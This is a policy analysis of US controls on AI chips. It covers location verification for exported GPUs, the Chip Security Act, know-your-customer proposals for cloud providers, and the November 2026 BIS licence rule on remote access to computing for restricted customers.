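A smuggler could copy a chip's secret key onto another device and leave that device in Porto, where it could answer location checks meant for a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that people with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, and in small tests they re-identified up to 100% of chips. Those tests are weak evidence of how well the method would work across millions of chips whose owners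 were trying to defeat it.

A smuggler could also disconnect the chip from the internet. Some honest owners do this too, for example to protect patient records. But if all 4,000 chips from one order went offline in the same week, BIS would have a good reason to send an officer.

### CSET's comparison of the methods

In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the main ways of finding out where a chip is. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

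| Method | CSET's verdict |
|---|---|
| An inspector visits | Meets all four criteria |
| The chip answers timed signals ("ping-based" checks) | Meets all four criteria |
| The owner posts the chip to an inspector | Not secure enough |
| The owner shows the chip on video | Not secure enough |
| Software keeps an inventory | Not secure enough |
| GPS, or a guess from nearby networks | Not secure enough |

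Some of the rejected methods also did badly on accuracy or on whether outsiders could verify them. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, which only two methods currently do.

The researchers then compared the costs of physical inspections and ping-based checks in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. The result therefore does not depend on any one guess about prices, although it could still depend on an assumption shared by all the scenarios. Feldgoise also told Tavenner that ping-based checks have "serious limitations". In its summary of the cost study, CSET favours a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections. Officers would use the signals to decide where to go, which the Inspector General found BIS was doing badly.

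### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that can do some of this checking. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but the company would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

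On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software uses server data and response delays to check whether chips are at their authorised locations, and it covers more than 100,000 processors, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia will also send inspectors to sites, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

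A neocloud that bought 4,000 chips will now have to account for all of them, which should make it harder to resell half. However, 100,000 processors is a small fraction of what Nvidia ships in a year, and the requirement may not cover a front company that buys through two distributors and never calls itself a cloud provider. Nvidia and the other sellers in the chain also have to enforce the rule against their own customers.

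Huang told senators on December 3 that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling". In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he offered to share information with the government. BIS could compare Nvidia's location records with its own licence files and with reports from other sellers.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would cover the advanced chips on the EAR's control list and the computers that contain them, and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

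The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. As quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), the bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year after it becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce could choose ping-based checks, but "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would also count.

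That choice will largely decide whether the law is effective. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, points out that periodic audits need not be random, so an owner who knows the date can move hardware before the inspectors arrive. If Commerce accepted inventory software without a secure check of location, it would rely on a method CSET found too easy to fool.

In July, lawmakers sought to add the Act and two other measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) calls this a new escalation in the US-China technology rivalry. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval they needed to be included. As of December 4, Congress had not yet published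 the final text or voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law.

### Objections from industry and customers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. His account is easier to believe now that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence uses reply times to judge where chips are.

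IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the cost of equipment for ping-based checks at under $1 million, about the price of four of the servers in the Lisbon order. IAPS is the think tank that first worked out the idea in detail. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* suggests that an update to the chip's built-in software, or firmware, could be enough to add the feature. Companies would also have the cost of handling false alarms, which is harder to estimate.

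BIS does not need to track chips in real time, which Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues is not feasible at scale. If each of the 4,000 Porto chips answered once a month, the server would handle 48,000 short messages a year, which is trivial for a computer.

Security objections deserve more weight. Any new channel into a chip gives hackers something to attack, and customers may worry about what else it could do. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that building kill switches and backdoors into chips would be a gift to hackers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that location software would confirm only a chip's approximate region, not what models it trains or what data it processes. The group adds that chip operators already track power consumption and temperature, which reveal more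 about a customer than its region does.

This is a good answer for a system that only signs random numbers, but it is less reassuring about what governments might add later. The IAPS paper raises the possibility that regulators could one day remotely lock or slow down chips in restricted places. The operator of a data centre in Porto might accept a monthly location check and still not want to depend on hardware that the US government could switch off. Congress could ease this worry somewhat by banning remote shutdown, though a later Congress could repeal the ban.

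China has exploited such fears. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for tracking. CSIS raises the possibility that buyers elsewhere will turn to suppliers outside the United States. How many would do so depends on how good the alternatives are. Customers who need the fastest chips have few other suppliers today but may have more in five years.

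### What the right address leaves out

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates three things a government might want to verify: where a chip is, who is using it and what they are using it for. A signed reply from Porto verifies only the chip's location. The chip would still reply in the same 5 milliseconds if the reseller changed owners or rented it to a customer in Shenzhen.

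Tech Policy Press gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The delay measures only the distance between the chip and the trusted server, so it would be the same for either customer. To find out who had rented the machines, an officer would have to ask the company that keeps the accounts.

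## How cloud providers identify their customers

Cloud providers may know little about their customers. When the US Commerce Department asked in 2021 what providers collected from new customers, commenters replied that there was no standard set of data. Providers normally asked for an email address and a means of payment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). A customer can supply both in a few minutes without speaking to anyone.

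### Four steps borrowed from banking

Banks have to ask their customers for much more information than cloud providers do, and most proposals for cloud providers copy banks' procedures. American law requires banks to identify their customers and their customers' owners, verify this information, assess the risk, examine risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to FinCEN (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*).

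Suppose a cloud company rents out the 4,000 chips near Porto. Someone opens an account in the name of a games studio in Warsaw and asks for one H100.

A cloud provider identifies a customer by collecting its name, its address and the names of its owners. The form takes two minutes to fill in, and the customer can enter false information.

To verify a customer's answers, a cloud provider has to compare them with something the customer does not control. If the customer says it is a Polish studio, the provider can look it up in Poland's company register, ask a director for a passport and a live picture, or call the studio on a number the provider found itself. These checks delay the sign-up. Charging a card is instant, but it only proves that the customer can use the card.

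The company uses the risk rating to decide how much checking is worthwhile. It can't question in detail every student who wants a chip for an evening, and one chip for an evening would be of little use to a weapons programme. If the studio instead wants 1,000 chips for 90 days, it will pay $5.4 million at an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, so the company can easily afford a few hours of a compliance officer's time.

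Monitoring continues for as long as the account is open. If a customer's administrators start logging in from Shenzhen, or a stranger in Hong Kong starts paying the bills, the original identity check is out of date. A cloud provider can suspend an account within minutes, whereas a hardware seller can't switch off a server it has already shipped. Reporting a suspicious customer is harder for a cloud provider than for a bank. A bank has a legal duty to report and knows which agency to tell, but most countries have no such agency for cloud providers.

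### The 2021 order and the 2024 proposal

On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order was a response to hackers who rented American servers for an attack and then moved to new ones, sometimes through foreign resellers that kept no record of the hackers' identities. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for reports on foreigners who trained large AI models on American clouds, and for identity checks by foreign resellers.

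Commerce proposed a rule to carry out both orders in January 2024. It covered "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), in which a provider rents out processors, storage or networks and the customer runs its own software on them. Even free trials counted. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text. Before opening an account, the provider would have to obtain the following from every foreign customer and foreign beneficial owner:

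- their name, including any other names a business uses
- their address and the places from which they would use the service
- for a company, where it is incorporated and who its beneficial owners are
- how they pay and where the money comes from, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and a telephone number
- the internet (IP) addresses from which they reach the account, with the date and time of each visit

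The proposal counted anyone who owned at least 25% of a company, or had substantial control over it, as a beneficial owner. That is stricter than the 50% affiliates rule for exports, which is based on ownership alone. The provider could verify identity through documents or by other means, as long as it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It would also need a written policy on when to refuse a customer, allow restricted use during the checks or close an account. It would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

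American providers would also have had to supervise their foreign resellers. Each reseller would have needed its own written identification programme, and the provider would have had ten days to produce a copy if the Commerce Department asked. A provider that knew a reseller had failed to fix a problem would have had 30 days to end the relationship. Providers would therefore have been responsible for the quality of their resellers' checks, though they might still not have known who the customers were.

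A provider could be exempted from the identification requirements if it ran an approved programme to deter abuse. It would watch for red flags, such as dubious identity papers or unusual account activity, and respond by contacting the customer, restricting payment methods or suspending the account. Commerce would also consider whether the provider helped investigators and shared red flags with other providers through a consortium. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes this alternative as more promising than the identity checks, particularly if a consortium linked the providers.

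The exemption did not cover reports on AI training. A provider would have to report to Commerce within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer's deal could result in a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and state how it paid. It would also estimate the number of operations in the training run, give the run's start and end dates, name the type of chip and describe how the customer protected the model's weights. A deal could become reportable partway through if the model turned out more capable than planned.

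The proposal left the technical definition of such a model for later. CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* recommended a threshold in computing power that BIS could adjust. Biden's order had already given a provisional figure of 10²⁶ operations. If the 4,000 H100s near Porto ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, reaching it would take:

**10²⁶ ÷ (4,000 × 989.4 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years**

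A customer could therefore rent the whole $125 million order for a year and a half without triggering a report. The identity checks would have applied to much smaller customers, but they were not designed to show what anyone was training.

### What became of the proposal

Commerce received 522 comments on its proposed rule, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which had directed Commerce to require the training reports and reseller checks. Trump's own 2021 order is still in force, so Commerce could finalize the part of the rule on identifying foreign customers.

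AGORA lists the customer-identification rule as proposed but not enacted, and Commerce does not appear to have withdrawn it. American providers must still refuse customers under US sanctions, but no general rule requires them to identify their customers. The November 2026 licence rule for remote computing addresses the problem only for certain customers, through chip exports.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

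The 2024 proposal would have required cloud providers to check every foreign customer, however small. A few months earlier, Egan and Heim had suggested checking only customers who use enough computing to train a leading AI model, but checking them thoroughly, wherever they are from.

Providers already have the number they need for this, because they bill customers by the chip-hour. Multiplying the hours by the chip's speed gives an upper limit on the number of operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount of computing that went into GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, which they put at $50 million. Outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. For H100s running at full speed:

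**Threshold in chip-hours = 2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (989.4 × 10¹² × 3,600) ≈ 5.6 million**

A customer using all 4,000 Porto chips would reach the threshold in about 58 days. Egan and Heim also proposed warnings, for example at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which this customer would reach after 29 and 47 days. The calculation assumes that chips run at full speed, which they never do in real jobs, so some customers come under scrutiny too early. Developers also run experiments before the final training run, and may use two to four times as much computing in total as that run needs.

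The threshold would have to change over time. In 2023, the amount of computing used for leading models was doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate, the largest models would use 8 to 64 times as much after three years, and a fixed threshold would cover many ordinary companies. But better training methods also let developers build equally capable models with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Egan and Heim wanted government and industry to review it regularly.

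Above the threshold, a provider would collect company papers, the names of directors and board members, and the birth dates, nationalities and home addresses of the owners. It would ask in general terms what the computing was for and investigate anyone to whom the customer sublet it. It would then report customers that fitted a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible signs include:

- a place on the Entity List or the US sanctions list
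- owners, directors or heavy data traffic with links to a country of concern
- money from an unclear source
- a request for far more computing than today's leading models need

Egan and Heim wanted export rules to stop providers from selling above-threshold computing to Entity List companies without a licence. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because it might drive those customers to Chinese suppliers, and because a provider can limit or end cloud access at any time but has no such control over a chip shipped to China. On this view, a Chinese company is safer as a cloud customer than as an owner of chips. The argument holds only if the provider notices when a customer becomes dangerous and someone then acts.

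Egan and Heim proposed a new unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme, with help from BIS, FinCEN and technical experts. The unit could make spot checks, impose serious fines and reward employees who reported violations. Egan and Heim also wanted an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and names countries that don't meet them. The United States could threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused to join, though they preferred to start with persuasion.

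### Which parts governments have adopted

No country has adopted the scheme as a whole.

| Part of the scheme | Closest measure in force |
|---|---|
| Identity checks by cloud providers | India requires them for all customers; in the US, exporters of certain chips to China must describe the recipient's checks |
| A threshold in computing power | The EU and California use one for AI developers; the US uses one for data centres that serve certain customers |
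| Reports on high-risk customers | Exporters must list some remote users when they apply to send those chips to China |
| A government unit for cloud customers | None in the US |
| An international standard | None |

In April 2022, before Egan and Heim wrote their paper, India's computer-emergency agency, CERT-In, ordered cloud and data-centre companies to record customers' validated names and addresses, ownership and reasons for hiring the service, and keep the records for at least five years. China also has real-name rules for cloud customers. Identity checks are therefore feasible on a national scale, although neither country designed its rules to identify AI developers.

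California came closest to adopting Egan and Heim's idea. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing to train a very large model, and to ask about the customer's business purpose. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. California's later law on advanced AI, like the EU's AI Act, places duties on developers of large models but not on cloud providers.

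The federal government has attached its requirements to chips. The customer lists and descriptions of KYC procedures in the table come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China. The earlier AI Diffusion Rule, since rescinded, addressed cloud providers directly. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, the rule added a red flag directing providers to ask certain foreign customers who were training very large models whether they planned to export the resulting models.

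The threshold in the November 2026 rule also differs from Egan and Heim's because it measures the computing power a data centre supplies at one time, rather than the total a customer uses over months.

### What providers do without a mandate

Large cloud companies have commercial reasons to know their biggest customers. An order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team, and Egan and Heim note that the provider may check such a customer just to make sure it can pay. Small customers get less attention. At Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, a new user can open an account online with an email address, a telephone number and a card. New accounts usually start with little or no allowance for the most powerful AI machines, and users must request more. The companies introduced these limits mainly to manage capacity and prevent fraud, but the requests also give staff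 a chance to ask questions.

It is unclear how many providers go further. In its low estimate of the 2024 proposal's cost, the Bureau of Industry and Security assumed that five of the 25 main American providers had already done the work needed to set up an identification programme, but it did not name them.

Some smaller companies compete on speed and price. Vast.ai, for example, is a marketplace where people rent out their own machines. It accepts cards and cryptocurrency, and a new user can start a job within minutes of confirming an email address. This suits a student with a small project, but someone who wanted thousands of closely connected chips would have trouble finding them there and would probably end up talking to another provider's sales team.

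AI developers have tightened their own rules more visibly than cloud providers. They sell access to finished models, so their checks protect the models more than the chips. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began asking organisations for a government identity document before they could build on some of its most advanced models. Each document can be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder to open accounts in bulk. In February 2026 OpenAI added identity checks for users who wanted fuller access to its models for cybersecurity work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began asking some users for a photo identity document in April 2026.

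In September 2025, Anthropic introduced a rule against serving customers that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China. The rule would stop a Hangzhou games company's subsidiary in Lisbon from using Claude, but not a German-owned engineering firm that works for Chinese military intelligence.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on the answers. It said some of the traffic came through resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. Anthropic traced the companies through IP addresses and other technical data. The sign-up checks did little to stop organisations willing to open thousands of accounts, though stricter identity checks on each account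 would have made the operation more expensive.

### How customers can avoid the checks

Cloud providers also have trouble identifying customers who buy through resellers. A provider that sells 1,000 chips' worth of computing to a reseller sees only the reseller's account and payment, not who uses the chips. The 2024 proposal tried to solve this by making the provider responsible for the reseller's checks, but a provider can't tell from a reseller's written policy whether the reseller's staff follow it.

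A customer can also use somebody else's identity. The proposal would have exempted accounts whose holder and owners were all American, which would have given foreigners a reason to pretend to be American. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that they could recruit American "strawman" subscribers, or invent an American identity and sign up through an American IP address. It expected the rule to be "a mere inconvenience" to sophisticated states. Shell companies can similarly hide who is behind a business account. Egan and Heim had hoped the new American register of beneficial owners would help, but FinCEN has since exempted American companies from it.

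Identity checks may not stop hackers who use other people's accounts. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) expressed doubt that the proposal would stop Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that had broken into the networks of American infrastructure companies. The group used valid accounts, so even a perfect check on the person who opened an account would not reveal who was using it later. This problem matters less for AI training, because the real customer would soon notice a bill for thousands of chips.

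Someone who wants a lot of computing could divide the work among several cloud providers. Some bank customers similarly split their cash deposits, a practice called structuring, because American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. If a customer divided 5.6 million chip-hours, Egan and Heim's threshold, equally among three providers, each would see only a third of the total, too little to trigger even the first warning.

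Splitting a training run across cloud providers is much harder than splitting cash deposits across banks, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and work best in one cluster. But a developer could use one provider for early experiments and another for the final run. To detect this, providers would have to compare customer lists, which competition law may restrict. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. It would match a customer that used the same name or tax number with every provider, but not one that used a different shell company with each.

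The simplest way to avoid an American check is to rent from a provider outside the United States. CSET pointed out that BIS has no jurisdiction over such providers and recommended common rules with allies. Akin Gump reported that commenters feared honest AI developers would also leave American providers to avoid the paperwork. Some businesses do seem to react this way. After India's 2022 order, several companies that sell virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, removed their servers from the country. However, those companies sold anonymity and could put ordinary servers almost anywhere, while a customer who needs thousands of advanced chips has fewer options, most of which depend on American hardware.

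### Privacy and cost

A provider that checks identities collects copies of passports, home addresses and login times, which hackers would like to steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed the identity-document photos of about 70,000 users. A list of everyone training a large AI model, with the names of their owners and the security arrangements for their models, would be even more attractive to a foreign intelligence service.

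CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, argued that a rule requiring providers to identify only foreign customers would still make them collect information from Americans, because they would have to find out who was foreign. It also argued that Commerce had no authority to require them to collect Americans' information. The first argument is hard to fault, however the courts might have ruled on the second.

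The official cost estimates were low. BIS expected an operations manager to spend about 20 minutes checking each new foreign account, at a cost of $39. It assumed that each provider would open 100 to 1,000 of these accounts a year and that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The top figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which BIS thought would not be affected. But 1,000 new foreign accounts a year looks far too few for the largest clouds, which have millions of customers. At the same rate, a provider with a million new foreign accounts a year would pay $39 million annually.

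ITIF warned that the rule could take resources away from work that finds and stops attacks. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, said there was no substantial evidence that the proposal would work. Both objections are stronger against checking every foreign customer than against checking only those above Egan and Heim's threshold. Few customers would then need an investigation, and a $50,000 investigation would add only 0.1% to a $50 million computing bill.

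### The evidence from banking

Banks have followed know-your-customer procedures for decades at great expense. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States.

Governments have recovered very little criminal money through anti-money-laundering rules. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1%, and probably about 0.2%, of the criminal proceeds laundered through the financial system. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that 1.1% of criminal profits in the EU were ultimately confiscated from 2010 to 2014. The policy researcher Ronald Pol calculated in 2020 that compliance cost businesses over a hundred times what authorities recovered from criminals.

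These figures are rough, since nobody can count criminal money accurately. They also leave out any crimes the checks deterred and any cases investigators solved with bank records. But if the checks had made laundering very difficult, criminals would presumably not still be moving such large sums through banks.

Cloud providers have some advantages over banks in screening customers. A bank has to find a few suspicious payments among millions of ordinary ones, while only a handful of models had used as much computing as GPT-4 as of 2023. A large training run also takes weeks, which gives the provider time to ask more questions or cut the customer off. If the provider stops the run in time, it has nothing to recover.

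A cloud provider that acts too late cannot take back the computing a customer has already used. Police can freeze a bank account years after a crime, but a customer who has finished training a model can copy it and leave. Even if the provider interrupts a training run, the customer may not lose the work, because developers regularly save their progress and can continue on other chips.

Cloud providers also lack the institutions that support banks. Egan and Heim count 166 national financial-intelligence units that exchange information through the Egmont Group. If a bank in Lisbon reports a suspicious customer, the Portuguese unit can ask its counterpart in Singapore about the customer's owner. A cloud company in Porto with the same suspicion could search the internet, call the customer or write to the US Bureau of Industry and Security.

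The banks' early history shows the risk of leaving rules unenforced. American regulators did little to enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reports rose sharply across the industry, as did customers' efforts to avoid being reported. Much larger penalties have not ended noncompliance. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to commit money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years.

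## Licences for data centres that rent computing to restricted customers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could usually rent them abroad without anyone in the deal needing a licence. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The EAR control the movement of goods, software and technology, but when a customer in Shenzhen runs a job on a server in Malaysia, the server stays in place and the customer receives only the results.

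BIS took a similar view of software. A company could put a program on an American server and let foreigners use it online, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

The 2009 and 2014 opinions became much more important once the United States restricted AI chips in 2022. iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List, used cloud providers and other third parties to get access to Nvidia's A100 chips, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Later deals were much larger. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, described an arrangement between ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and Nscale, a British neocloud with a data centre in Norway. Nscale's formal customer was Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, which supplied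 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Under the opinions, Nscale did not need a licence to rent the chips to Spring, although selling them to Spring would have required one because of its Chinese parent.

BIS issued its rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS takes public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. The rule came amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, as McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*.

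BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations called unprecedented for a BIS rule, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The rule also uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, wherever earlier rules had "Artificial Intelligence", a change that a footnote attributes to an executive order. An "SI semiconductor" is therefore just an AI chip, and the term doesn't imply that machines outperform people.

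### What needs a licence

Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, anyone who exports advanced chips, or computers that contain them, needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing to restricted customers. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The data centre can be anywhere abroad. The same rule applies to anyone who later moves the chips or computers between or within foreign countries.

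China is the main target, but country group D:5 had 22 members in January 2025, including Russia, Iran, Lebanon and Iraq, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework*.

"Knowledge" has its usual EAR meaning, which includes awareness of a high probability. If the Texas server maker learns that the data centre near Porto has agreed to rent 1,000 of its 4,000 H100s to the Lisbon subsidiary of the Hangzhou games company, it needs a licence to ship the servers to Portugal. It doesn't need one if it has checked the tenants properly and believes that they are all German drug companies.

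The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so the operator cannot avoid it by renting to a Singapore reseller that it knows will pass the computing on to Hangzhou. It also covers computing provided "for" a restricted company as well as "to" one. The server maker can't rely on the EAR's *de minimis* provisions, which normally exempt foreign-made products containing only a small share of controlled American parts. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule still applies to an American chip inside a foreign-made server.

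The results for new contracts in Porto would look like this:

| Customer | H100s rented | Licence under the new section? |
|---|---|---|
| The Hangzhou games company's Lisbon subsidiary | 700 | No, because the volume is below the limit |
| The same subsidiary | 800 | Yes |
| The same subsidiary, with half the chips at a linked site in Madrid | 1,000 | Yes, because linked sites count together |
| A Lebanese bank | 800 | Yes |
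| A Shanghai retailer's European arm, to recommend products to shoppers | 2,000 | No, because of an exception |
| The German engineering firm that secretly works for Chinese military intelligence | 2,000 | Probably, but only if somebody finds out whom the work is for |

### The limit of 12 million

BIS sets the limit at 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", meaning the combined total processing performance of the chips. For H100s, that works out as:

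**12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 chips**

A customer would reach the same limit with about 333 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each. ByteDance's 2,000 chips in Norway have a combined TPP of at least 72 million, six times the limit.

TPP is a measure of speed, so the limit does not restrict how long a customer can keep the computing. A customer just below the limit, whose chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed for 90 days (7.776 million seconds), could perform:

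**758 × 989.4 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.776 million ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations**

In 90 days, this customer could perform far too few operations to train one of today's leading models. Training GPT-4, which used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would take the customer just over two years. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶, more than 200 times what the customer could perform in 90 days. The largest training runs of 2026 have probably used more.

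The limit looks less strict when compared with the computing used to train an efficient Chinese model. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At that rate, 758 chips could repeat the run in about 153 days. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where an H100 performs twice as many operations per second as at 16 bits but has the same TPP. A developer can therefore perform more operations within the same allowance by working at lower precision.

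A company could also rent just under the limit from several data centres. BIS covered the simplest case by adding up the computing at "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Porto operator also owns a linked site in Madrid, 500 chips at each count as 1,000. Two unconnected operators would each count only their own chips.

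This loophole is of limited use for training one large model, which is hard to split between sites. It is more useful for running a finished model, because an operator can send one user's question to Porto and the next user's to Madrid. Separate sites would also suit small experiments. BIS wrote the rule with the "training or running" of advanced models in mind, but the limit hinders training more than running.

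### One customer or all of them together

BIS's explanation of the rule leaves it unclear whether the limit applies to each restricted customer separately or to all of them together. In one passage, BIS describes access "to or for an entity" headquartered in a listed country. In others, it refers to data centres that supply "companies". The law firms' summaries differ in the same way. Wiley uses the singular and Morrison Foerster uses the plural. The word "aggregate" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to a total across customers or only to a total across chips.

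Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each want to rent 400 H100s from a data centre near Porto. Each would have about 6.3 million TPP, and together they would have about 19 million. If the limit applies to each customer, the operator can sign all three without a licence. If it applies to the total, the operator needs a licence when the second customer signs, even though that customer is renting no more than the first.

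The rule's purpose favours counting each customer separately. BIS says it wants to stop restricted companies from training advanced models, and three rival companies are unlikely to pool their chips to train one. Counting restricted customers together is easier to enforce, though, because a single Chinese company could otherwise rent through several subsidiaries and present them as unrelated. It also fits BIS's description of the target as data centres that supply significant volumes of computing. Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious operator will probably count all its restricted customers together. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies address the threshold and the method of aggregation in their comments to BIS.

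### New tenants for old chips

The BIS rule covers changes of use after export as well as the export itself. Otherwise, an operator could fill its data centre with approved tenants and replace them a month later. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country, so an operator can make a transfer under the EAR without moving the chip.

If the Porto operator starts with German tenants and later agrees to rent 1,000 chips to the games company's subsidiary, it must get a licence before it provides the computing. This applies even if the operator bought the servers second-hand and had no part in the original export. The clause therefore covers changes that an ordinary end-use statement would miss, but the operator has to notice them. It may find out late that the German drug company has sublet its chips or been bought by the games company.

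BIS promises to review these licence applications case by case, which is more lenient on paper than its presumption against selling such chips to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. Egan and Heim argue that cloud access is easier to withdraw than hardware, which would be a reason to treat the two differently. But BIS has not promised to approve any particular share of applications, so the policy may turn out to be only slightly more lenient in practice.

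BIS gave data centres that were already providing more than the limit to restricted customers before the rule 90 days to get a licence. Those without one by February 17, 2027, will "face future export restrictions". The timing is tight because BIS's target for deciding licence applications is also 90 days. Shipments already under way when the rule took effect must arrive by December 21, 2026, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of work by the research firm of that name.

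The threat of future restrictions is strongest against companies that want more chips. A neocloud such as Nscale must buy each new generation to stay in business, so it would risk a great deal by ignoring BIS. The threat is weaker against an operator that has all the chips it expects to need and a Chinese tenant who will pay for them until they wear out.

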